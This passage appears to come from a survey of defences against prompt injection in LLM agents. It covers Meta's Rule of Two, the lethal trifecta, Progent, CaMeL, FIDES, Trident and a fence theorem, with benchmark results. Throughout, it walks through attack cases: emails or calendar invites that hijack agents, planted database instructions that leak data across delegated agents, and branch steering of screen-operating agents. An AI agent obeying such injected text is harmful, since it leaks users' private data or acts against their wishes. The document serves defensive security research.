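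Meta applies the same reasoning to three other hypothetical agents. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private details, so a person must confirm every booking or payment. It may visit only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, because it could leak private data by putting it in an address it composed itself. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely, but its browser starts without any of the user's logged-in sessions. A coding agent inside a company can change production systems, so Meta filters everything the agent reads by author.

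An agent can sometimes change configuration within a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet without access to anything sensitive, then loses the ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. This switch is safe in only one direction, because the web pages remain in the agent's context. If the agent could communicate again, it might follow an instruction from one of those pages and send out the private data it had since collected.

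Meta describes this switch as "disabling communication", but under its own definition the agent's access to internal systems would also have to be read-only. An agent that could still modify those systems would have all three properties, and an instruction from a web page could make it delete files there.

### The lethal trifecta

One of the two earlier ideas Meta credits comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025) reports in *Chromium Docs* that Chromium's security guidelines have told programmers since 2019 to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

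The other is Willison's own. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending private data.

He aimed his warning especially at people who assemble their own agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Someone might add an email tool, which supplies both private data and untrusted content, and then a tool that loads web pages, which supplies a way to send data out. GitHub's official MCP server alone combined all three capabilities. It could read public issues, which an attacker could have written, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code. Vendors have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by closing the route out, but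 they cannot do this for tools that a user has combined.

The lethal trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's Rule of Two also covers sensitive systems and any power to change state. Every agent with the trifecta therefore breaks the Rule of Two, but an agent can break the rule without being able to leak anything. For example, an agent might read customer complaints and be able to delete records from a company's main database, but not send data out. It lacks the trifecta, yet a malicious complaint could cause it to wipe the database. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's broader rule for this reason.

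### Harm without private data

Meta's original diagram of the rule marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe". Willison soon objected that this combination can do harm even when the agent has no access to private data or sensitive systems, and that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, private or not. An agent without that property may freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that do not matter to its user's security. His example was an agent confined to a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

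This reply deals with the database example, because a company's main database is plainly a sensitive system. But the reply also makes the rule harder to apply. Besides checking whether the agent has access to private data, a developer must consider every system the agent can change and decide whether a malicious change would matter. If the developer overlooks a sensitive system, the agent will seem to comply with the rule when it does not.

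Ayzenberg's reply also leaves out harm to people other than the user, so Willison's objection still holds for them. Meta's research assistant can fill in forms on any website, so a malicious page could make it send spam or false complaints to a third party without affecting anything its user cares about. Meta says the rule is not sufficient against some threats, including the spread of spam.

Meta also says that the rule does not sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of injection, such as false information in a reply. A design that follows the rule can fail if the user approves a warning without reading it. Some useful agents do not fit the rule, including those that work in the background when nobody is available to approve their actions. Meta is researching whether other models could eventually supervise such agents. For now,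 it describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Willison considers the rule the best practical advice available while there is no reliable defence against injection.

### Progent's rules for individual tool calls

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, so Email-Bot may read an entire mailbox when its task concerns one project. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy engine that sets much narrower limits. It checks each tool call against a list of rules written for the current task. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. For the running example, the list might be:

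- Allow a mailbox search if the search term is the project's name.
- Allow an email if the manager is the only recipient.

Progent applies rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks any call that matches no rule. It would therefore block the email to the stranger. By default, it then sends the model an error message that explains why it blocked the call and repeats the user's task, so the agent can carry on with the summary. A developer can instead have Progent end the session or ask the user what to do.

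A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read any untrusted data. This avoids Willison's objection to using a model for this job. But if the user says "do what Alice asks in her email", the tools needed depend on an email the agent has not yet read. Progent therefore lets a model propose changes to the policy during the task. The model first decides whether a tool call might justify a change, without seeing the result of the call. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

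At that point an attacker can influence the proposal, so Progent checks it with software that contains no language model. Write *A(P)* for the set of all tool calls that a policy *P* allows. When the model proposes a new policy *P′*, an SMT solver, a program that tests logical formulas, determines whether

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

Progent checks whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one would allow. If so, it treats the change as a narrowing and applies it automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This is one way to meet Google's requirement that agents not raise their own privileges.

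But narrowing a policy can still favour the attacker. Suppose the initial policy allows email to anyone. A malicious message might cause the model to restrict future email to the attacker's address, and the solver would accept this because it narrows the policy. The attacker gains no permission beyond those in the initial policy, so the protection depends on how strict that policy is.

### How Progent performs

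Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write its policies. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though it approved every policy expansion automatically in that test, to represent a careless user. When the initial policy stayed fixed throughout the task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, though the researchers assumed a reviewer alert enough to reject a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would not often have been asked to approve one.

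Progent interfered little with useful work in these tests. Singh and Srinivasa quote Progent's own figures, in which benign utility fell from 79.4% to 76.3% and utility under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that try to make a travel agent choose a different but legitimate hotel. Progent cannot stop an attack that needs only the permissions the user's task requires. It also does not address misleading text in the agent's answers.

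*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a competing defence, reports less favourable results from an adapted run of Progent on all 629 of AgentDojo's original attack pairs. Attacks succeeded in 24 pairs (3.8%), and the agent completed 59 of 97 tasks (60.8%) when there was no attack.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model both ran the agent and wrote the policies. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker goal, and ran the test three times. They also tried an adaptive attack.

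| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the workspace setting, Progent halved the agent's utility without preventing any attacks, because none succeeded there even without a defence. In the tests with GPT-4o, utility under attack had risen with Progent. A likely reason for the difference is that the small model wrote poorer policies, though Narisetty and colleagues did not test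 this separately.

The adaptive attack result is weaker evidence for Progent than it appears. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their attack was less persuasive to the agent itself, which would explain why it succeeded less often than the standard one. They tried only one handwritten design and did not use automated optimisation, which has produced stronger attacks on other defences. They also did not test an attack that uses only tools the policy already allows, and they left out the travel setting because the small model got stuck in very long loops there. They conclude that Progent withstood this test but that its resistance to a serious adaptive attacker remains unproven.

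Accurate policies are also harder to write for longer tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, which makes it easier to write an accurate policy in advance. All 60 tasks in the paper's own benchmark require such changes. They average about seven steps and 33 tools, compared with three or four steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Progent's task completion rate dropped sharply on the new benchmark, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of assigning accurate permissions across so many tools.

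Even an accurate rule may lack the information it needs. Progent checks the arguments of a tool call but does not track where they came from. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email, the policy must allow payment to the account given there, and the account number looks the same whether the supplier or an attacker wrote it. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that a monitor could also check the origin of each argument, which would require labels that stay attached to data as the agent uses it. They note that a monitor limited to tool inputs and outputs cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

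## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

Progent checks every tool call, but the model requesting those calls has still read the stranger's email. Another approach is to decide what the agent will do before it opens any email. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a policy, which defines what an agent may do, from a plan, which lists the steps it can take to complete a task. A stranger's email cannot add a step if the plan is made from the user's request alone and ordinary software enforces it.

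Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They also want the agent's output to be safe for whoever receives it, so it should not contain text that could hijack another agent or a link that leaks data. They describe six design patterns that work towards these aims by limiting the tasks the agent can do.

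### Six design patterns

The strictest pattern is the action selector, in which the model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the page for changing a password. Malicious text in the order records has no effect, because the model never reads them. But developers have to foresee every useful action. An assistant that searches a user's files loses most of the benefit of a language model under this pattern, because the model can't read the files to pick out "tax-related" documents that nobody had labelled.

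The map-reduce pattern lets models read untrusted text, but only one piece at a time. Suppose a user wants an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The agent then collects the files marked "yes" and sends them. An instruction hidden in a file can get that file wrongly marked as an invoice, but it cannot affect any other file. An attacker could achieve the same result by submitting a fake invoice. The model that writes the covering email must see only the yes-or-no answers, because opening the files would expose it to the injection. This pattern works when a task splits into small separate questions, but many tasks do not.

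Plan-then-execute is more permissive. The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. It can then read the results as it works, but it cannot call a tool that is not on the list, so an injection cannot introduce a new action. But this also means the agent cannot change the plan if it discovers that the task needs something else.

The dual-LLM pattern uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text, so the planner never sees that text. Code-then-execute extends this by having the planner write a program, which can handle more complicated tasks because it can include loops and conditions. In both patterns, the planner cannot revise its plan based on the untrusted text.

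Context minimisation deals with the user's own message, so it does not fit on this scale. A customer asking a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to offer a large discount. The system therefore turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's message before a model writes a reply from the query results. The reply will not reflect anything in the request that the query left out, and the customer can still influence the query.

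### What an injection can change in a fixed plan

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate plan-then-execute with an assistant that can use the user's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before reading anything, the assistant makes a plan with two steps:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to John Doe's address, with the text left blank for now.

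An attacker can send the user a calendar invitation that contains instructions. The instructions cannot make the assistant delete mail or write to a stranger, because neither action is in the plan. But the model reads the invitation before it fills in the blank, so the attacker may be able to dictate the whole message. The email might leave out a meeting, or ask the boss to approve a security request, and it would come from the user's real account.

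Writing the plan as a program does not solve this. The program would read the calendar, have a separate model format the entries, and email the result to the boss. The formatting model would still read the invitation, and its output would become the text of the email.

A plan protects more when it fixes more of each step. Suppose a file assistant commits to using only one command that finds files and one that moves them. If the plan leaves the file names and destinations open, an injection can make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A similar problem arises when a user asks for a reply to an email that came from an attacker. The plan has to include searching the user's mail and writing back to the sender, and the injection can influence what the assistant searches for and what it puts in the reply.

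### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. It uses a privileged model, which plans and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which processes untrusted text and has no tools. A piece of ordinary software called an orchestrator passes material between them. In the running example, where the user wants a summary of project emails sent to their manager, the pattern works like this:

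1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks for the project emails.
2. The orchestrator fetches the emails and stores them in a variable, EMAILS. It tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of EMAILS. The orchestrator gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as SUMMARY.
4. The privileged model requests an email to the manager with SUMMARY as its text. The orchestrator substitutes the actual summary and sends the message.

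The stranger's instruction to forward the top email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The privileged model passes on the summary without reading it.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the untrusted text. As Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the original pattern allows this if the information comes in a restricted form, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a version for coding agents, in which the quarantined model converts third-party documentation into a formal list of functions, with each name limited to 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive that conversion, but the planner also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

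### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, puts the code-then-execute pattern into practice. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works and give a sample program. Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. The planner sees the request and the list of tools, but none of the messages. It writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language, with three steps:

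1. Read the channel and store the result as "messages".
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from "messages", and store it as "email". The answer must have the form of an email address.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to "email".

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It makes the tool calls itself and calls the quarantined model as it would any other function. It also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security policies, which are short Python functions that allow or deny the call.

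An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step or change the message to Bob, but might trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. The plan here fixes the text but not the recipient, the reverse of the schedule example. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case in a formal model of agents. An injection could not alter the subject or body of an email, but the recipient's address came from untrusted text and kept its "untrusted" label.

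The whole program exists before any of it runs, so software can also check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's program into a map of every path it could take and test the paths against rules, such as one that forbids an agent from cutting a computer off from the network without approval from the incident response team. If a path breaks a rule, the software shows that path to the planner, which can rewrite the program before any tool has run. The check can reject safe programs because it assumes a loop could repeat any number of times. *SPA* (2026) describes another system that checks a complete plan, then runs it with an interpreter that cannot add, remove or reorder steps.

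Narisetty and colleagues cite AgentDojo results in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

CaMeL completed far fewer tasks in later tests on the same benchmark. *Trident* (2026), a paper about a competing system, reports that with no attack CaMeL completed 42% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 83% and 87% for undefended agents. The choice of model may explain part of the difference, since the 77% result came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and CaMeL depends on a planner that can write a correct program without seeing the data. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in these tests either.

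### Control flow and data flow

CaMeL's planner never reads untrusted text, which prevents attacks on control flow, meaning the choice and order of the agent's tool calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines control-flow integrity as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it; otherwise, set a reminder". Untrusted data may affect which branch the agent takes, but it cannot create a new one.

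A data-flow attack leaves the plan unchanged but alters the values that pass through it, for example by replacing Bob's address with the attacker's. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses another example, in which a plain dual-LLM agent handles both an email and some private notes. An injection makes the quarantined model copy the notes into its draft reply, which the agent then sends as planned. The notes leak even though the planner made no error and the injection never reached it.

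The dual-LLM pattern therefore protects control flow but not data flow. CaMeL also protects data flow by recording where each value came from and who may read it. These records are a form of the trust and secrecy labels used in information-flow control. A policy could block sending the notes to anyone not authorised to read them, even though the plan includes sending a reply. Without such policies, which someone has to write, CaMeL protects only control flow.

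### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a system in which one agent delegates work to others can be vulnerable even when every agent runs CaMeL. They built one with three agents: an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

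The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planner trusted the whole request. The planner wrote a program that sent the Slack message to Julie and then emailed the data to the attacker.

The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The receiving planner gets the instruction in ordinary language and the summary as a variable whose contents it cannot read. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the separate channels. The last two figures are close, so the standard attacks rarely exploited this weakness, but the applicant example shows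 that a deliberate attacker can. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the remedy, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

### Agents that operate a screen

A fixed plan seems badly suited to a computer-use agent, which clicks and types, and normally looks at a screenshot after every action to decide what to do next. A planner that has no access to the screen cannot check whether a page has loaded or a pop-up has appeared.

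Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write a single program with branches for the situations it expects. They observed that these situations are often predictable, even though the number of possible screens is practically unlimited. For example, almost any task on the web may begin with a cookie banner. The program deals with each situation in three stages:

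1. **Observe.** A quarantined model that can read images describes the current screenshot.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares the description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and reports whether it holds.
3. **Act.** The interpreter follows the matching branch, which might click a button at coordinates the image-reading model has supplied.

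The resulting programs are long:

| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL for computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

About half of each computer-use plan is fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt, but they are still useful. On 60 tasks, the full version completed 58% within three attempts, compared with 18% for a simpler version without the three-stage method.

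Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. An undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the tasks that OSWorld can score automatically. With a fixed plan, the agent completed 57% of those 109 in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% in a single attempt. They call the 57% figure an upper bound, since counting the best of five assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. To save money, they also limited the undefended agent to 15 steps per task, which cut its overall score to 38%, against a published 58% with 50 steps. The loss compared with an unrestricted frontier agent is therefore probably larger than the 57% figure suggests.

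The planner mattered much more than the model that read the screen. Three very different screen-reading models each completed 65% to 68% of the 60 tasks within five attempts. Among nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, completing 12, and weaker planners often left out the fallback branches. Foerster and colleagues expect fixed plans to work better as models improve at reasoning.

A fixed plan stops an injection from adding new actions, but the agent still chooses between the plan's branches based on the quarantined models' output. If deceptive content on the screen makes that output wrong, the interpreter can follow a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It could, for instance, take the agent to a malicious website through a click that the plan allows.

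Policies on individual tool calls offer little help when an agent works by clicking on a screen. A request to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click at certain coordinates might log in, delete a file or open an advert, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screenshot against the web page's underlying code, and using a second model to check the first model's reading of the screen. Their attacks got past both checks, and making the checks stricter caused more false alarms on legitimate tasks.

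### Tasks whose steps are in the data

Foerster and colleagues think that a plan with enough branches can handle many tasks that seem to require replanning. Results on the AgentDyn benchmark, whose tasks all require an agent to change its plan, suggest otherwise. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on the benchmark's 60 tasks with four models, CaMeL completed none of the tasks, though no attack succeeded either.

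The AgentDyn tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a notice on a checkout page telling the buyer to log in first. A planner could prepare a branch for a login page, just as Foerster and colleagues prepared one for cookie banners. Li and colleagues used CaMeL's published code, so with better preparation CaMeL might complete some of the tasks it failed. But no planner can list in advance everything a colleague might ask for in an email.

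*Trident* grades tasks by how much they depend on untrusted data. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" specifies the whole action. A request to finish the jobs in Jane's email about the weekend's buffet specifies the source and topic, but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look. In that last case, no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants, because the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in the email.

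For requests in the middle, the system in *Trident* gives the planner limited information from untrusted text. Suppose Jane has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to deal with it and pay from the team's account. The planner never reads the email, but it can query a quarantined model to find out whether the email contains an invoice and which of three approved suppliers sent it. The amount stays hidden in a variable and is subject to a spending cap. The account number comes from the company's own supplier records, so a claim in the email that the bank details have changed does not affect where the money goes.

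The system measures how much the planner learns in bits. An answer with *r* possible values costs log₂ *r* bits, so the yes-or-no question costs 1 bit and the choice between three suppliers costs about 1.58. An administrator sets a budget, *β*, for these answers and another, *σ*, for signals about whether an action succeeded or failed. If everything else stays the same, including the user's decisions and the models' random choices, the number of different courses of action, *N*, that an attacker can bring about has a limit:

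*N ≤ 2^(β+σ)*

The two questions about the caterer's email have six possible combinations of answers, so the attacker can use them to choose among at most six courses of action. With both budgets at zero, the attacker cannot change the agent's course of action. *Trident* includes a computer-checked proof of this limit.

The limit is weaker in practice than it sounds. A typical run on the paper's own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, and 24 bits in total allow about 17 million courses of action. Even a single bit can cause harm if one of its two options is harmful and the policy allows it. In the main tests, the budgets were too high to stop anything, so the protection came from hiding the text, enforcing the policies and asking the user to approve some actions.

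Even with that protection, Trident completed between 54% and 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 9% or 10%. In 43 of the benchmark's 45 tasks, untrusted content determines part of the plan. CaMeL's inability to replan caused only some of its failures. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed.

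Trident also did poorly on tasks where the content determined which actions to take, completing only 22% to 41% of them under attack. It was least secure on the three tasks like "do what this email says". If the user approved every request, 14% to 28% of attacks on those tasks succeeded.

The user can also vouch for the content. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items. Their agent can ask the user to endorse the email once, then treat the list as trusted and carry out all ten items without asking for approval each time. If an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user does not notice, the agent will carry that out too.

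## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, which is a form of information-flow control. In this method, software labels each piece of data on arrival, gives anything derived from it a label at least as strict, and checks the labels before each action. Costa and colleagues apply it to the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step as it goes, without needing a complete plan in advance.

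### Labels, the lattice and the join

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a piece of data. The simplest version has two values, trusted (*T*) and untrusted (*U*). A confidentiality label records who may see the data. It can also have two values, public and secret, but Costa and colleagues mostly use a finer version that lists everyone allowed to read the data. For an email, they list the sender and the recipients.

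Agents constantly combine data, so the software needs a rule for labelling the result. Suppose A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another. If a model writes a report from both files, only B and C may read it, because A has no right to the second file and D has no right to the first. For integrity, a single untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. The operation that combines two labels is called the join, written ⊔:

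*{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}*

*T ⊔ U = U*

The notation *x ⊑ y* means that label *y* is at least as strict as label *x*. So *T ⊑ U*, and *{A, B, C} ⊑ {B, C}* because removing a reader makes a label stricter. Some labels, such as those of the two files above, cannot be ranked against each other, but any two labels have a join, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Mathematicians call such an ordered set a lattice (more precisely, a join-semilattice), and Dorothy Denning proposed using lattices for information flow in 1976. A full label pairs a trust label with a set of readers, so *(U, {B, C})* marks untrusted data that only B and C may read.

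Language models make labelling harder because a model reads its whole context at once, and nobody can reliably trace its output to particular sentences. The safe rule is to give the output the join of every label in the context. A single untrusted email therefore taints the context, so everything the model produces afterwards is labelled untrusted.

### Checking a tool call

A tool call carries one label for the decision to make it and another for each argument. Kolluri and colleagues define a policy as the strictest label acceptable in each position. If *ℓ* is the label on the decision, *ℓᵢ* the label on argument *i*, and *π* and *πᵢ* are the corresponding limits, the software allows the call when

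*ℓ ⊑ π* and *ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ* for every argument *i*

They name two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** The model must have decided on the call in a trusted context. The policy can also require certain arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, to be trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** Everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

In the running example, the user wants the agent to send their manager a summary of project emails. Suppose the agent finds two emails. A colleague sent one to the user and the manager, so all three may read it. The stranger sent the other only to the user, so only those two may read it. Once the agent has read both, its context is untrusted, and the user is the only person allowed to read everything in it.

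The stranger's email now makes the model request a call that would forward a private message to an outside address. The trusted-action policy blocks the call because the context is untrusted. The permitted-flow policy also blocks it because the stranger is not allowed to read the private message.

Both policies stop the attack, but they also block the summary the user asked for. The model is in the same untrusted context when it decides to send the summary, and the summary draws on the stranger's email, which the manager has no right to read.

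Each policy leaves a gap when used alone. Permitted flow would let an injection send the manager a misleading message, provided it contained only material the manager may read. Trusted action would let the agent send a secret to anyone if no untrusted text influenced the decision, on the assumption that such a decision reflects what the user wants. For most tools that send data out, Costa and colleagues require a call to satisfy only one of the two policies, so the agent may send data to someone not on the list of readers, but only if no untrusted text could have influenced that decision. Other consequential actions, such as payments and deletions, must satisfy the trusted action policy.

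### How FIDES avoids tainting the context

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, adapts the dual-LLM pattern to keep untrusted text away from the planner. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with that of the context. It passes the planner any field that would leave the context's label unchanged. It stores the rest in variables and passes only the variable names. For example, an email's timestamp might stay visible while its subject and body are hidden.

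An isolated model with no tools then summarises the hidden emails, as in the plain dual-LLM pattern. FIDES labels the summary untrusted. But the trusted-action policy still allows the call to email the manager, even though the body is untrusted, because the planner requests the call in a trusted context.

In other tasks, the planner needs information from the untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner can send the isolated model a yes-or-no question. Constrained decoding, which stops a model from generating anything outside a prescribed format, limits the answer to "true" or "false". The planner then uses the answer to decide whether to create the event.

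FIDES adds the form of an answer to the answer's label and ranks forms by how much information they can carry. A true-or-false answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then let the planner act on an untrusted true-or-false answer but not on untrusted free text. The attacker still controls that true-or-false answer, and may also control the date and guest list because the isolated model extracts them from the email.

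If a fixed-form answer is not enough, the planner can read a variable's full contents. This taints the context, and from then on FIDES blocks any call that requires a trusted context.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

In tests published in May 2025, Costa and colleagues used two OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because, without the checks, the FIDES planner could still open an untrusted variable and follow the instructions in it. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either planner.

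The count of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as an attack. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, all in the Slack setting, but Costa and colleagues judged that none was a real injection. They excluded from their counts calls that the benchmark scored as successful although the policy had blocked them, actions the policy allowed because they leaked nothing, and injections that changed only the text of the agent's reply.

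The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With the same checks enforced, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. With the checks off, hiding text in variables reduced task completion by only 6.3 points with o1 but by 23.7 with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated model. These losses exclude the effect of enforcing the checks. With the checks on, an o1 agent using FIDES completed about 23 points fewer tasks than an undefended one.

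Some failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because anyone might have written the file. Other failures came from planner errors. In one Slack task, the planner tainted its context unnecessarily by listing all the channels when the user had already named the right one.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if any transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see the transaction amounts but not the untrusted descriptions. It guessed that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password without opening any descriptions, and the task succeeded. The policy allowed this because it checks what influenced a decision, not whether the decision was sensible.

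The tested version of FIDES also left out constrained decoding, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. The results therefore give little evidence of how well restricting answers to a fixed form works in practice.

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues reported that FIDES, using the 2025 reasoning model o3-mini, completed 50.1% of AgentDojo tasks without needing anyone's approval. The figure rose to 59.1% when they told the planner which labels and policies applied and made it justify opening a variable.

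### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Rules that limit who may read which data can forbid disclosures the user wants. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who emails to request a meeting. A classical security property called noninterference requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on private data, so the assistant would violate it by doing what Alice asked.

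*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026 by Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey, uses a different standard. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if an injection reveals only what an outsider could also have learned from the reference agent.

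Suppose an attacker emails Alice's agent the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. The attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting, so the agent is still relatively secure against this injection. If the email also asks for a password-reset code and the agent sends it, the agent fails the test, because the reference agent would never send that code to anyone.

The formal definition compares two runs of the agent with different secrets but the same untrusted input. If the attacker sees something different in each run, the agent leaks the difference between those secrets. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets whose difference it leaks, some untrusted input makes the reference agent leak that difference too.

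That input may differ for each pair of secrets, which creates a loophole. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret number and learn whether the guess is right. For any two possible numbers, guessing one of them tells them apart, so an injection that reveals the whole number at once passes the test, even though each honest guess gets only a yes or a no. Dongol also defines a stricter, "uniform" version that closes this loophole by not letting the reference agent's input depend on the secret.

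### Why tools must go before the first untrusted read

A fence is a rule that revokes some of an agent's tools once the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol's fence theorem applies if the monitor revokes every tool an injection could call at the first untrusted read and never grants any of them back. Every plan is then relatively secure, however the attacker words the injection, under these conditions:

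- Each injection causes a single tool call. It does not run a program that could alter values the plan uses later.
- The moments at which the model obeys do not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refused calls. The theorem compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one untrusted read and the next.
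- The run eventually ends. For runs that may go on for ever, the model must not be able to obey injections for ever.

Three versions of one plan show why it matters when the agent locks the tool that sends messages. In each, the agent already has some private data in memory, and it reads a stranger's email and a secret.

| Version | Order of steps | What an injection could send |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Email, secret, lock | The secret and the data in memory |
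| Middle fence | Email, lock, secret | The data in memory |
| Early fence | Lock, email, secret | Nothing |

The model may act on the email at any time after reading it. The middle fence locks the tool before the agent reads the secret, but until then an injection can make the agent send whatever it remembers from earlier work. The early fence prevents this because the tool is never unlocked after the agent reads the email.

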